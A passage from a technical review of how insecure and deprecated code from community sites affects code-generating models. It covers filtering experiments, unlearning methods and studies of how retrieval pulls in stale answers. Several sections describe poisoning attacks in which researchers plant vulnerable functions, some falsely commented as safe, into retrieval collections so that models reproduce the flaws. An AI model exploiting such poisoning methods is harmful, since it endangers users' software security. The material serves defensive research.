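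Quantity also favours other sources. Community answers make up about 1.1% of the distinct tokens in the training data of the largest StarCoder2 model. Suppose a pattern's influence depends only on how often it appears. For answers to supply half of all the examples of `shell=True`, the pattern would have to be about 90 times as common per token in them as in the rest of the data:

0.989 ÷ 0.011 ≈ 90

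That is possible for a narrow topic that people mostly discuss on Stack Overflow, but it seems unlikely for a setting found in many programs and manuals. The calculation may still understate the effect of answers because they are written as replies to questions.

The kinds of faults are also weak evidence. In Rashidi's samples, the models wrote secret values into their code and the human answers did not, so the models probably learned to do this elsewhere or as a result of being trained to write complete programs. A fault that appears in both model code and human answers still need not have come from the site. *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2025) measured how closely answers from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 resembled the accepted ones. Two correct answers to the same question will often be similar even if neither writer has seen the other's, so high similarity would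 not show copying.

Version numbers in a model's output can help date the text it learned from. When DeepSeek specifies version 5.11.4 of a Java testing library and the latest is 6.1.3, the older number suggests roughly how old that text was. It does not identify the source, because the same number would have appeared in thousands of project files, tutorials and answers at the time.

A long verbatim match would be better evidence that the model learned the code from a community answer, especially if it included something unusual, such as a misspelled variable name or an odd comment. A one-line call to `torch.lstsq` is too short to show this, because many programmers would write it identically. Even a long match can mislead, because the model may have learned the code from a GitHub project that copied the answer.

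Searching an open training set would help with this problem. StarCoder2's is a good candidate because its developers documented the Stack Overflow and GitHub portions separately. A researcher could collect the model's deprecated and insecure completions, search both portions for matching passages, and count the matches in each. Passages found only in the Stack Overflow portion would be the strongest candidates for direct influence. Wang and colleagues tested a StarCoder2 model but did not run such a search. Neither Rashidi nor Sajadi and colleagues searched training data for the sources of their models' output.

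A search of the training data can only show that the text was available to the model. The model might have written the same code without that text if the pattern also appeared in many other places. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model without the suspect answers and compare the two models' output.

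## Experiments that change the training data

In a training experiment, researchers train two identical copies of a model, one on the original dataset and the other on the same dataset without the suspect code. They then give both copies the same programming tasks. If the second copy's code has fewer faults, the removed code probably caused the difference. Researchers cannot establish that cause by counting faults in a finished model's output.

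Pretraining a large model twice would be very expensive, so most of these experiments fine-tune two copies of a small model that someone else pretrained, then compare them. Both copies were already trained on plenty of flawed code during pretraining, so the comparison shows only the effect of flawed code in fine-tuning.

### Removing flawed functions

The largest such experiment is by Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*. They collected 4.4 million Python functions from GitHub, each with a short description, and checked them with Semgrep, a static analyser. It flagged 4.98% for faults of many kinds, and another 0.84% had syntax errors. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on all the functions and another on the 4.2 million that passed. Each copy then wrote 551,641 functions from descriptions it had not seen in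 fine-tuning.

| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on everything | Fine-tuned without flawed functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functions with a flagged fault | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| All flagged faults | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security faults (calculated from the published shares) | about 5,100 | about 5,000 | about 2,800 |
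| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Removing the flawed functions cut the share of faulty output by almost two-thirds. It did not clearly reduce correctness. The fine-tuned copies differed by one point on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests, and that difference could easily be chance.

Most of the faults were unrelated to security. A common one was leaving out the parentheses after a function's name. Security faults fell by about 45%, compared with 69% for all faults. Some of the security faults may also be harmless. In one example, the first copy hashed a vehicle's listing number with MD5 and the second used the stronger SHA-256, though security may not matter there.

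The researchers also used Semgrep both to choose which functions to remove and to grade the output. Its flags were reliable, since the researchers checked 400 by hand and agreed with 391. But the second copy may have learned to avoid only the faults Semgrep can detect, and nobody measured the others. The remaining faults may come partly from pretraining, which for DeepSeek-Coder included text from Stack Exchange.

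In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) filtered training data by security alone, using the scanner Bandit to remove 6% of 113,811 Python functions. They trained one copy of CodeT5, a small model, on all the functions and another on those that remained. Only one of the five test prompts showed a security difference between them. When asked to look up a user in a database, the copy trained on everything inserted the username directly into the query, which lets an attacker alter the query. The other copy passed the username separately, which is safer. Both answers needed repairs before they would run. When asked to run a shell command, neither copy wrote code that ran anything, and one repeated the same two lines 54 times. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak.

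### Old data and community answers

None of these experiments removes only community answers or only deprecated functions. Improta and colleagues' data contained some outdated code, which they count as a compatibility fault, but compatibility faults made up less than 0.1% of the faults in either copy's output.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment on the age of training data. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on web pages collected in May 2013, then continued training month by month up to July 2024. Some runs used only each month's new pages, while others mixed in pages from earlier months, for example half new and half old.

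Li and colleagues then measured how well the models predicted accepted answers on Stack Exchange sites and the official documentation of two Python libraries. Repeating old pages could worsen predictions for Stack Overflow and PyTorch, but it improved them for mathematics and for NumPy, a library for numerical work. This matches model output, in which deprecated functions were common for PyTorch and rare for NumPy. Old training data therefore seems to do the most harm for software that changes fastest.

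The experiment varied the age of web pages in general, so it cannot separate Stack Overflow's contribution from that of other sites. It also measured how well the models predicted text and did not examine the code they wrote. A model that predicts an accepted answer well scores well even if the answer is insecure.

### How many bad examples it takes

A 2024 study by Cotroneo and colleagues, as summarised by Improta and colleagues, varied the share of vulnerable code in fine-tuning datasets of fewer than 700 functions each. As the share rose, the amount of vulnerable code the models wrote rose more than proportionally. A few hundred bad examples can therefore change a model's behaviour if they make up a large part of the last data it trains on.

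That study simulated deliberate corruption of the data, and its result applies imperfectly to ordinary bad answers, which make up a much smaller share of training data. If insecure answers were of average length and as common as the audits of general code found, they would make up about 0.02% to 0.08% of the distinct tokens in the largest StarCoder2 model's training data. In Improta and colleagues' dataset, about 1% of the functions had a security fault.

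Ordinary bad answers also appear alongside good ones. Someone corrupting a dataset can choose examples that all teach the same fault, but a page about running `ping` may contain a safe answer and a warning as well as code that uses `shell=True`. A model trained on the whole page learns both the safe and the unsafe versions. A model is more likely to pick up a bad habit from the site on topics where most answers are bad, such as encrypted connections in Java, than on topics where most are sound.

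*Poison with Style* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on ordinary vulnerable code from public projects did not significantly increase some dangerous weaknesses in their output, including command injection. The paper attributes the low rates of these weaknesses mainly to the models' earlier safety training.

This result and the benefit of filtering could both be real, though they seem to conflict. A pretrained model may already write insecure code at a certain rate. More insecure training code would then barely change that rate, while a large amount of clean code would lower it. Improta and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on unfiltered functions left the number of security faults almost unchanged, and fine-tuning on filtered ones nearly halved it.

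### Removing deprecated functions from a trained model

Researchers have also tried removing what a finished model learned from old code. The two main approaches are unlearning, which trains the model to stop producing certain text, and model editing, which trains it to produce a specified replacement.

Unlearning can easily damage a model. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried four existing methods on copyrighted code. The methods removed about 90% of the target code, but the models lost more than 60% of their general coding ability. Some models refused to write code or repeated a single symbol. Jiang and colleagues developed PROD, a less damaging method that later researchers have built on.

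One of these later methods is CURE, from Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*. It combines unlearning with training on the correct replacement. For StarCoder2 with 3 billion parameters, the version based on PROD works as follows:

1. The researchers collect about 11,000 pieces of code that stop just before a function call, each with a continuation that uses a deprecated function. Most come from old programs. The rest are current code where the model still chose the deprecated function.
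2. For 6,919 examples, they add a second continuation that uses the replacement. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites the continuations for old code, and for current code they use what the programmer wrote.
3. PROD lowers the probability of the deprecated function. It takes the model's probabilities for the next token, sets the unwanted token's probability to zero, and shares it among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. The model then trains towards these new probabilities.
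4. A second loss compares the two continuations and rewards the model for preferring the replacement.
5. Training lowers the sum of the two losses.

The second loss has the same form as the one for preference models:

loss = −log σ(a_new − a_old)

Here *a* is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token in a continuation. Averaging stops the loss from penalising `torch.linalg.lstsq` just for being longer than `torch.lstsq`. If the old continuation averages −0.5 and the new one −2.0, the model prefers the old function and the loss is 1.70. If training reverses the two values, the loss falls to 0.20.

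The results for StarCoder2 show why the method needs this second loss:

| | Deprecated function | Correct replacement | Neither | HumanEval, first attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 57.4% | 7.2% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| PROD alone | 11.7% | 18.6% | 69.7% | 14.5% |
| CURE with PROD | 4.2% | 51.6% | 44.2% | 15.2% |

The original model rarely produced the replacement, so when PROD redistributed the deprecated function's probability, most of it went to other functions. CURE moved much more of it to the replacement.

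The first three columns come from the same examples the model trained on, so they probably overstate the benefit. On current code excluded from training, the four models tested used deprecated functions only 4.9% to 10.8% of the time before this training. CURE still raised StarCoder2's use of the correct replacements on that code by 40% relative to the original model, compared with 30% for PROD alone.

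With the PROD version of CURE, the models solved 3% to 16% fewer HumanEval problems on the first attempt than before, and StarCoder2 had the largest drop. But Tran and colleagues describe the loss of general coding ability as minor.

### Suppressing a function or replacing it

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* argues that training towards one replacement can be too narrow. For example, a robot program could check whether an object has reached its goal by calculating the distance with `torch.linalg.norm`, the replacement for the deprecated `torch.norm`, or by comparing the coordinates with `torch.abs`. A model that chooses `torch.abs` avoids the deprecated function, but CURE's measure counts this as a mismatch.

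The study compared eight unlearning methods on three small models and found that Gradient Difference gave the best overall balance. This method trains the model to make completions with the deprecated function less likely, while reinforcing other completions that the model had already produced for the same code. The study also tested AdaLoRA-L, the editing method from *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, which identifies the layers that matter for one particular function but not for functions in general, and changes only those.

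The results below are for code that neither method used for training. The researchers chose this code because the original model used the deprecated function at least once in five attempts, so the starting rates of deprecated use are higher than in ordinary use.

| Model and measure | Original | Gradient Difference | AdaLoRA-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder: deprecated function | 33.9% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
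| Qwen2.5-Coder: replacement | 20.0% | 35.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder: HumanEval | 51.8% | 51.2% | 4.3% |
| StarCoder2: deprecated function | 28.1% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| StarCoder2: replacement | 14.5% | 15.1% | 35.8% |
| StarCoder2: HumanEval | 31.7% | 31.1% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder: deprecated function | 30.3% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder: replacement | 16.7% | 19.6% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder: HumanEval | 57.3% | 57.9% | 0.0% |

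AdaLoRA-L was the best at inserting replacements, but it nearly destroyed the models' general coding ability. In its original study, it had left HumanEval scores almost unchanged, with Qwen2.5-Coder's falling from 46.9% to 46.3%. The number of edits is a more likely explanation for the difference than unfamiliarity with the method, since three researchers worked on both studies. The original study reports a time of a few seconds per edit, which suggests that it tested edits separately, whereas the later one describes large-scale, repeated editing. If so, a developer could safely use AdaLoRA-L to correct one function, but not a whole library.

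The timing of the deprecation also mattered. After Gradient Difference, StarCoder2 still used deprecated functions 3.5% of the time if they were deprecated before its training data ended, and 16.0% if they were deprecated afterwards. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 1.7% and 12.2%. The researchers suggest that the training data already included the replacements for the first group, but for the second group contained only evidence that the old function was correct. However, the later groups contained only three and seven functions, and timing made little difference in the original AdaLoRA-L study.

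### Filtering bad examples or keeping their corrections

Filtering has the most direct evidence. In Improta and colleagues' experiment, it reduced faults without making the code less correct. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on secure code improved security without making the output less usable. Filtering is also simple, because a developer can run a static analyser over the data and drop whatever it flags.

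A model may need to see a flaw in training to recognise it later. A model that has never seen `shell=True` will not write it, but it may also fail to warn a user whose program contains it. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, training on examples for detecting vulnerabilities made models better at repairing them. Sajadi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since models warned more often about flaws that people had already pointed out on Stack Overflow. A filter that deletes answer 61307412 because of its code would probably also delete the comment explaining the danger.

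Filters also remove good code by mistake. A filter with the precision that Jallow and Bugiel measured for DICOS would discard about eight harmless posts for every insecure one.

Keeping a bad answer next to its correction also has a drawback, because in ordinary pretraining the model learns to predict the insecure snippet before it reaches the warning below. A developer could leave the snippet in the text but calculate the loss only on the warning and the repaired code, so that the model learns to respond to the fault without being trained to produce it. Selective loss of this kind is already in use. AdaLoRA-L, for example, scores layers using only the tokens of the new function's name. None of these experiments applied it to community answers or compared it with filtering.

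The evidence favours removing insecure code examples that have no correction and keeping those that do. Deprecated functions are harder to decide about because some older programs still need them. CURE trains a model to write the new function even when the surrounding code is old, which could break such programs. Filtering out all old code carries a similar risk, and Li and colleagues' results for NumPy suggest that old material remains useful where a library changes slowly.

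## Experiments that place flawed or outdated code in the model's input

A developer who removes bad code from the training data has to train the model again. Retrieval, which happens whenever an assistant searches the web, changes the model's input without retraining. It can add a current manual to that input, or a flawed answer that the model then copies.

### How often assistants retrieve community answers

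There seems to be no good public figure for how often assistants and coding agents open or cite Stack Overflow, or for how old the cited pages are. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations with search-equipped models in spring 2025. They counted Stack Overflow together with GitHub, Microsoft and several other sites, so Stack Overflow's own share is unknown. Only about 8% of the requests they sampled were for programming help.

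Users slightly preferred answers that cited this group of sites. But in a sample of about 800 conversations of all kinds, irrelevant citations correlated with users' approval almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim. A link to Stack Overflow may therefore make an answer more convincing without making it more accurate.

A link also does not prove that the model used the page. In *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025), researchers asked Gemini and Bing Copilot for code and related links. When asked for "the sources", the assistants often replied that they had written the code themselves. Asking for "more information" worked better.

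Stack Overflow's traffic records would probably not settle the question. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers documentation sites, reports that agents typically make one or two requests per session and one visit by an AI crawler can replace visits by many people.

*The enshittification of online search?* (2025) tested Google, Bing and Apple's search with 1,467 Python questions and found that Bing often shows code from Stack Overflow directly in its results. Semrush, a marketing software company, found that ChatGPT cited Reddit and Wikipedia more than any other sites, but its data is not specific to programming.

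The Stack Overflow pages that assistants retrieve are probably old, because the site gets few new questions. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* gives a figure of 2,640 for January 2026. A full year at that rate would add about 32,000 questions to a collection of roughly 24 million, or 0.13%. Search engines may favour recent pages, though, so the retrieved pages could be newer than the collection overall.

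### How retrieval chooses code

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, describe how a typical system works:

1. The system uses the programmer's request as a search query.
2. A program called a retriever scores every snippet in a collection by how well it matches the query, and ranks them.
3. The system places the top snippet, or the top few, in the model's input alongside the request.
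4. The model writes its code after reading both.

Some retrievers match words. BM25, the best known of these, gives a snippet a higher score if it shares more words with the query, especially rare ones. Others convert the query and each snippet into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare the two lists:

similarity = (q · c) ÷ (|q| × |c|)

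Here q and c are the embeddings of the query and the code. The top line multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Neither method checks whether the code is safe. If a programmer asks how to "run a shell command" in Python, a retriever that matches words may rank the insecure `ping` snippet above the safe one, because only the insecure snippet contains the word `shell`. That word is part of the setting that makes the snippet insecure.

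*CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 retrievers on pairs of code snippets that do the same job, one sound and one flawed. The table shows how often three of the retrievers scored the sound snippet higher. Random ranking would do so 50% of the time.

| Retriever | Insecure code, SafeCoder set | Insecure code, CVEFixes set | Deprecated functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voyage-code-3 | 57.5% | 69.6% | 57.3% |
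| OpenAI's large embedding model | 47.6% | 64.5% | 53.4% |
| BM25 | 51.1% | 56.8% | 17.7% |

On SafeCoder, 22 of the 23 retrievers scored between 44% and 58%, so most did little better than chance. They did better on CVEFixes, but the queries there were a model's summaries of the repaired code. Such a summary may mention the check that the repair added, and a programmer unaware of the flaw would not ask for that check.

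BM25's 17.7% may reflect ties rather than a preference for deprecated functions. The queries left out function names, so BM25 can give the same score to two snippets that differ only in a function name, and the test counted a tie as a failure. The published results also probably contain a copying error, because two pairs of retrievers have identical scores on six of the seven test sets.

Some retrievers accept instructions, but telling them to prefer better code made little difference. Geng and colleagues had more success training two retrievers on pairs of sound and flawed code. The training improved the retrievers' preference for sound code by 20% to 30% and barely affected how well they found relevant code. Models that used the retrained retrievers also wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities and deprecated functions. The training and test data for deprecated functions came from the same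 source, so that benefit may not extend to other functions.

### Adding one vulnerable example

Lin and colleagues tested what happens when a retriever finds vulnerable code. They used 12,053 functions from real C, C++, Java and Python projects, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The retriever searched a collection of the repaired versions, and four models wrote each function from a description with the top result in their input. The researchers then added to the collection one vulnerable function that closely matched the request and ran the test again.

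| Output judged vulnerable | Embeddings, before | Embeddings, after | BM25, before | BM25, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3 | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |

The study's headline result is that 48% of CodeLlama's output was vulnerable, but 29% was already vulnerable when the collection contained only repaired code. The added example therefore accounts for about 19 percentage points.

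The embedding-based retriever put the vulnerable function in the model's input for 38% of requests, compared with 5% for BM25. It also ranked the right snippet first 79% of the time, compared with 14% for BM25. A better retriever can therefore expose a model to more flawed code if that code is relevant.

Some weaknesses carried over into the output more often than others. In the tests with five vulnerable functions added, Lin and colleagues looked only at requests for which the retriever had returned vulnerable code. Among ten common weaknesses, cross-site request forgery, which also came up in the audit of Java answers, had the highest rate of vulnerable output, at 79%. The rate was 59% for command injection and 36% for unsafe file uploads.

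Another model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with the researchers in 72% to 84% of the cases they checked, depending on the language. Copying also can't fully explain some of the BM25 results. Adding nine vulnerable functions raised Llama 3's rate of vulnerable code from 22% to 33%, but vulnerable code reached the model in only 7% of requests. Copying could account for at most 7 of those 11 points, so something else must have contributed, perhaps inconsistent judging. The results for embeddings don't have this problem, but the exact size of the effect is still uncertain.

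In a second test, the researchers spread the vulnerable functions across the collection instead of matching them to particular requests. This is closer to how bad answers appear on a community site. CodeLlama's rate with embeddings rose from 29% to 36% when they added vulnerable functions equal to 20% of the collection, and to 52% when they added one for every repaired function.

Lin and colleagues also conclude that code in the input is riskier when it closely matches the request. In the first test, 53% of the output was vulnerable when the code and the request were at least 80% similar, compared with 28% when they were less than 20% similar. But the closest matches were also more likely to be vulnerable themselves (42%, compared with 8%), so the difference does not show that models copy close matches more faithfully.

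### Planted code and honest mistakes

The vulnerable functions in that study were real programmers' mistakes, although the researchers chose where to put them. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) used deliberately flawed code in *CodePoisonRAG*. They added 85 such Java and C functions, each suited to a request they expected, to 12,053 sound ones. All 85 appeared among the top three results for those requests.

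| Requests for which the model reproduced the flaw | Qwen 3.5 | Code Llama | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed function retrieved | 68 of 85 | 79 of 85 | 68 of 85 |
| Same, with security advice in the input | 34 of 85 | 60 of 85 | 51 of 85 |

With only sound functions in the collection, Code Llama still produced the weakness in 25 of the 85 cases, so the flawed functions roughly tripled that number. Here too, the size of the effect depends on which model judges the output. One found the flaw in 80% of Qwen's output, and another found it in 100%.

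The flawed functions had comments that falsely described them as safe. Code Llama reproduced the flaw in 79 cases with these comments and in 77 without them. A bad answer that makes no claims about security may therefore influence the model almost as much as one that claims to be safe.

Someone who plants code can also match it to a request they expect, whereas someone who makes an honest mistake was answering a different person's question. Other users can spot some honest mistakes, but Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* that planted material can look correct to a human reader.

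Gadey and colleagues also tested 50 requests other than those they had written the flawed functions for. A flawed function reached the model in eight cases, and the model reproduced a flaw in six of them. This suggests that models also copy flawed code that reaches them by chance, though eight cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

The audits allow a rough estimate of how often honest mistakes would turn up. Suppose a retriever returns three relevant answers, ignores their security, and the chance that each is insecure is p. If the three are independent, the chance of getting at least one insecure answer is:

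1 − (1 − p)³

If three answers are drawn independently, the chance that at least one is insecure is about 20% at the 7.1% rate that Rahman and colleagues found for Python, and 97% at the 70% rate that Chen and colleagues found for Java answers on encrypted connections. Real answers often copy one another, so they are not fully independent, but on a topic with so many bad answers, insecure code is likely to reach the model's input without anyone planting it.

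### Models that ignore current documentation

Models can also fail to use correct information. Ashik and colleagues tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries, all from versions released after the models' training data ended. The changes included 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified ones and 97 new ones. For each change, they asked the models for an example of the updated function, or of the recommended replacement if it was deprecated.

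In one version of the test, the input contained only a short notice, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and that programmers should use `numpy.histogram` instead. In the other version, the input also included the full documentation, with the function's parameters and often some sample code.

| Average across the models | Notice only | Notice and documentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
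| Followed the change at least partly, all changes | 75% | 93% |
| Followed the change at least partly, deprecated functions | 59% | 95% |
| Code ran, among outputs that followed the change | 43% | 66% |

Multiplying the first row by the last suggests that when the models had only a notice of the change, about 32% of all outputs both followed it and ran. When they also had the documentation, about 62% did. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code against the documentation raised the last row from 66% to about 74%. Most of the gain came from the self-check.

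Modified functions were the hardest. Even with documentation, only 58% of the outputs that followed these changes ran, compared with 77% for deprecated functions. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts more with what a model has learned. In many failures, the model used the right function but did not apply the change to its parameters.

A similar name can also mislead a model. In one case, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for NumPy's new function `unique_values`, but it called the older `unique` function and used `unique_values` as a variable name.

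Old knowledge does not explain every failure, however. Among outputs that followed the change but still did not run after the self-check, 48% failed for unrelated reasons such as syntax errors. With documentation and a self-check, models also rarely went back to an old function. Of the 2,970 outputs, 195 did not follow the change at all, and about 56 of those (less than 2% of the total) used the old function, alone or together with the new one.

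### What decides whether a model follows its input

All three experiments tested the 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama. When Gadey and colleagues gave it a flawed function that suited the request, it reproduced the flaw 93% of the time. When Ashik and colleagues gave it a short notice about a deprecated function, it used the replacement in 7 of 45 cases (16%). A general tendency to follow or ignore its input cannot by itself explain this difference.

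The form of the information probably matters. The flawed function was finished code that the model could adapt, whereas the notice only described what to do. With the full documentation, CodeLlama used the replacement in 40 of the 45 cases. But documentation contains explanations as well as sample code, so this does not show that the sample code made the difference. The documentation also did not always help. For modified functions, among the CodeLlama outputs that followed the change, the share that ran fell from 42% to 14% when the researchers added the documentation. A self-check raised that share to 64%.

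The model's prior knowledge probably matters too. Code Llama sometimes wrote the insecure patterns even when its input contained only sound code, so a flawed example may reinforce something it had already learned. A model has no such prior knowledge of a new function. Prior knowledge can also keep a model from copying a flaw. All three models in Gadey and colleagues' test reproduced the flaw in only half of the ten cases that involved rebuilding objects from stored data. The researchers suggest that the models often replaced the unsafe method with a safer one they knew.

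Explicit reminders to follow security advice made models copy fewer flaws, and reminders to check themselves made them use documentation more accurately. Neither kind was fully reliable, and both work only if the user or the system includes them.

Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. However, Sharma and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed that the tendency to ignore correct input has not disappeared.

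None of these three experiments paired a flawed snippet with a warning about that snippet. The security advice in Gadey and colleagues' test covered kinds of vulnerability, not the flawed function. Researchers could test whether a specific warning stops a model from copying a flaw by giving it the same request and flawed snippet with and without a comment that points out the flaw. On Stack Overflow, the flawed code is often a complete example and the correction only a short comment, so a model may be more likely to copy the flaw than to follow the correction.

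## Whether models can tell from a date that advice no longer applies

Many outdated answers have no comment marking them as outdated, but nearly all have a date. To use the date, a model has to read it correctly, weigh newer documents against older ones, and judge whether the older advice still holds. A model can be good at one of these without being good at the others.

An answer from 2016 that sorts words by length with `sorted(words, key=len)` still works in Python today. LangChain, a library for building programs around language models, changes much faster. According to *Still Fresh?* (2026), LangChain's code for AI agents was in the main project in 2024 but had moved to a separate project, LangGraph, by 2025. An answer about agents could therefore be out of date within a year. A model that always ranked newer answers higher would put the outdated LangChain answer above the sorting answer,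 which still works.

### Reading the right date

A search tool may supply several dates for one page, and some models confuse them. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, for example one that listed an ice hockey player's old team and one that listed the new team. They then asked which team the player belonged to on a date after the move. Each version came with its revision date and its collection date. The collection date should not matter, because downloading an old page does not update it.

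In one arrangement, the newer version's collection date was the day in the question and the older version's was the day after. In the other, the researchers swapped only these two dates. The swap lowered the share of correct answers by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%, mostly because it gave the old answer instead. In a smaller test, telling the models to ignore collection dates barely helped.

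Pages usually reach a model long after the date in question, and swapping collection dates had little effect when they were months after that date. The strongest models also did much better, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 losing at most about 2 points on the Wikipedia pages. Reasoning may partly explain this, since letting Qwen3.5 reason before answering cut its loss from 30 points to 11.

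### Newer dates in search rankings

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a newer date alone makes a passage seem more relevant. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, rank 100 passages for each search query. They then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the models rank the passages again. The top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, and one passage moved 95 places.

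The researchers also used pairs of passages that people had rated equally relevant. They added the date 1980 to the passage a model preferred and 2025 to the other. The four models in this test then reversed between 9% and 25% of their choices.

Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the dates. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling that brought in other passages would have made it newer. In the pairs, any reversal counted as a preference for the newer date. Neither test included a control with the same date on every passage, which would have shown how much the models' rankings and choices varied anyway.

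In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem. They tested 19 re-rankers, programs that reorder search results, on questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a football team. Each question came with one correct, current Wikipedia passage and 50 wrong ones, all with timestamps. Some of the wrong passages were outdated, and others were current but did not answer the question. Of the wrong passages that the re-rankers placed above the correct one, 84% to 98% were outdated.

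An and colleagues conclude that re-rankers favour older passages with fuller text. But the percentages also depend on the mix of passages. If nine in ten of the wrong passages were outdated, a re-ranker that ignored dates would score about 90%. GPT-4o's results are easier to interpret. It put the correct passage in the top five 99% of the time, but its average score was about the same as if it had always ranked that passage second. It could find the right subject but often ranked another passage, usually an outdated one, above the correct one.

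The best re-ranker also scored higher when the question asked for the "most recent" fact (66 out of 100) than when it only used the present tense (59). Programmers who ask how to do something rarely add that they want the current method.

The two studies can both be right. Fang and colleagues assigned dates to passages regardless of their content, so a newer date could determine the choice between similar passages. In An and colleagues' test, an older passage could contain more detail than the current one, and the date may not have outweighed that detail. A long Stack Overflow answer from 2012 beside a short one from 2025 is closer to An and colleagues' test.

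### One outdated document against a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested what happens when a model knows the current answer but reads an outdated document. They collected 317 once-correct recommendations that official sources later reversed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policies and 60 in software. For each, they wrote a one-line document that gave a year and the old recommendation.

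Their main measure is the poisoning rate:

poisoning rate = correct answers that became wrong ÷ answers that were correct without the document

For example, Qwen2.5-7B answered 48 of the 60 software questions correctly on its own. After reading the outdated documents, it got 17 of those 48 wrong, a rate of 35%. The rate excludes the 12 questions it had answered wrongly from the start.

The table shows the rates when the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model knew:

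| | Software | Platform policy | Law | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 39 of 51 (76%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 37 of 56 (66%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 58 of 64 (91%) |

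Every model was most resistant in software except Llama 3.1 8B, which did better in law. The models may have seen the newer functions so often in public code that one sentence was not enough to override them, but the study did not test this.

These prompts also falsely introduced the outdated document as the "most current" documentation. With a neutral heading and no instruction to follow the document, the rates for medical questions were 37% for Qwen2.5-7B and 30% for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the instruction raised them to 75% and 66%. For software questions, the rates were 29% and 16% with a neutral heading and no instruction, and 35% and 29% in the instructed test, but the samples are too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

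The models followed current documents just as readily. In the medical test, a current document never made a correct answer wrong, and it corrected 97% to 100% of the wrong answers. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark with 96,124 questions, also found that models tend to give confident wrong answers when they read outdated information.

Knowing more did not always protect a model from outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every subject correctly without documents, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. In software it overturned only 2 of 18, a sample too small to give a reliable rate.

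A model may also label a document as outdated and follow it anyway. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to label the medical recommendations, it labeled all 87 outdated ones as superseded. When separately prompted to follow the document, it still got 35 of 53 questions wrong. Its labels were not very accurate, though, since it also labeled 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded.

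### The same document before and after a change

Ahmed and colleagues selected 50 recommendations for which official sources showed when the old advice had stopped applying. They gave the models the same old document twice and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. This isolated the effect of the date, which comparing an outdated document with a current one would not do, because their content also differs.

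PyTorch's deprecation of `torch.lstsq` in June 2021 can illustrate the method. A model would read a 2020 document that recommends the function, then choose between it and its replacement, `torch.linalg.lstsq`. The old function is the right choice if the question is dated December 2020, and the replacement is right if the question is dated December 2022.

The second measure is the applicability gap:

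applicability gap = share of old answers while the advice is valid − share of old answers afterwards

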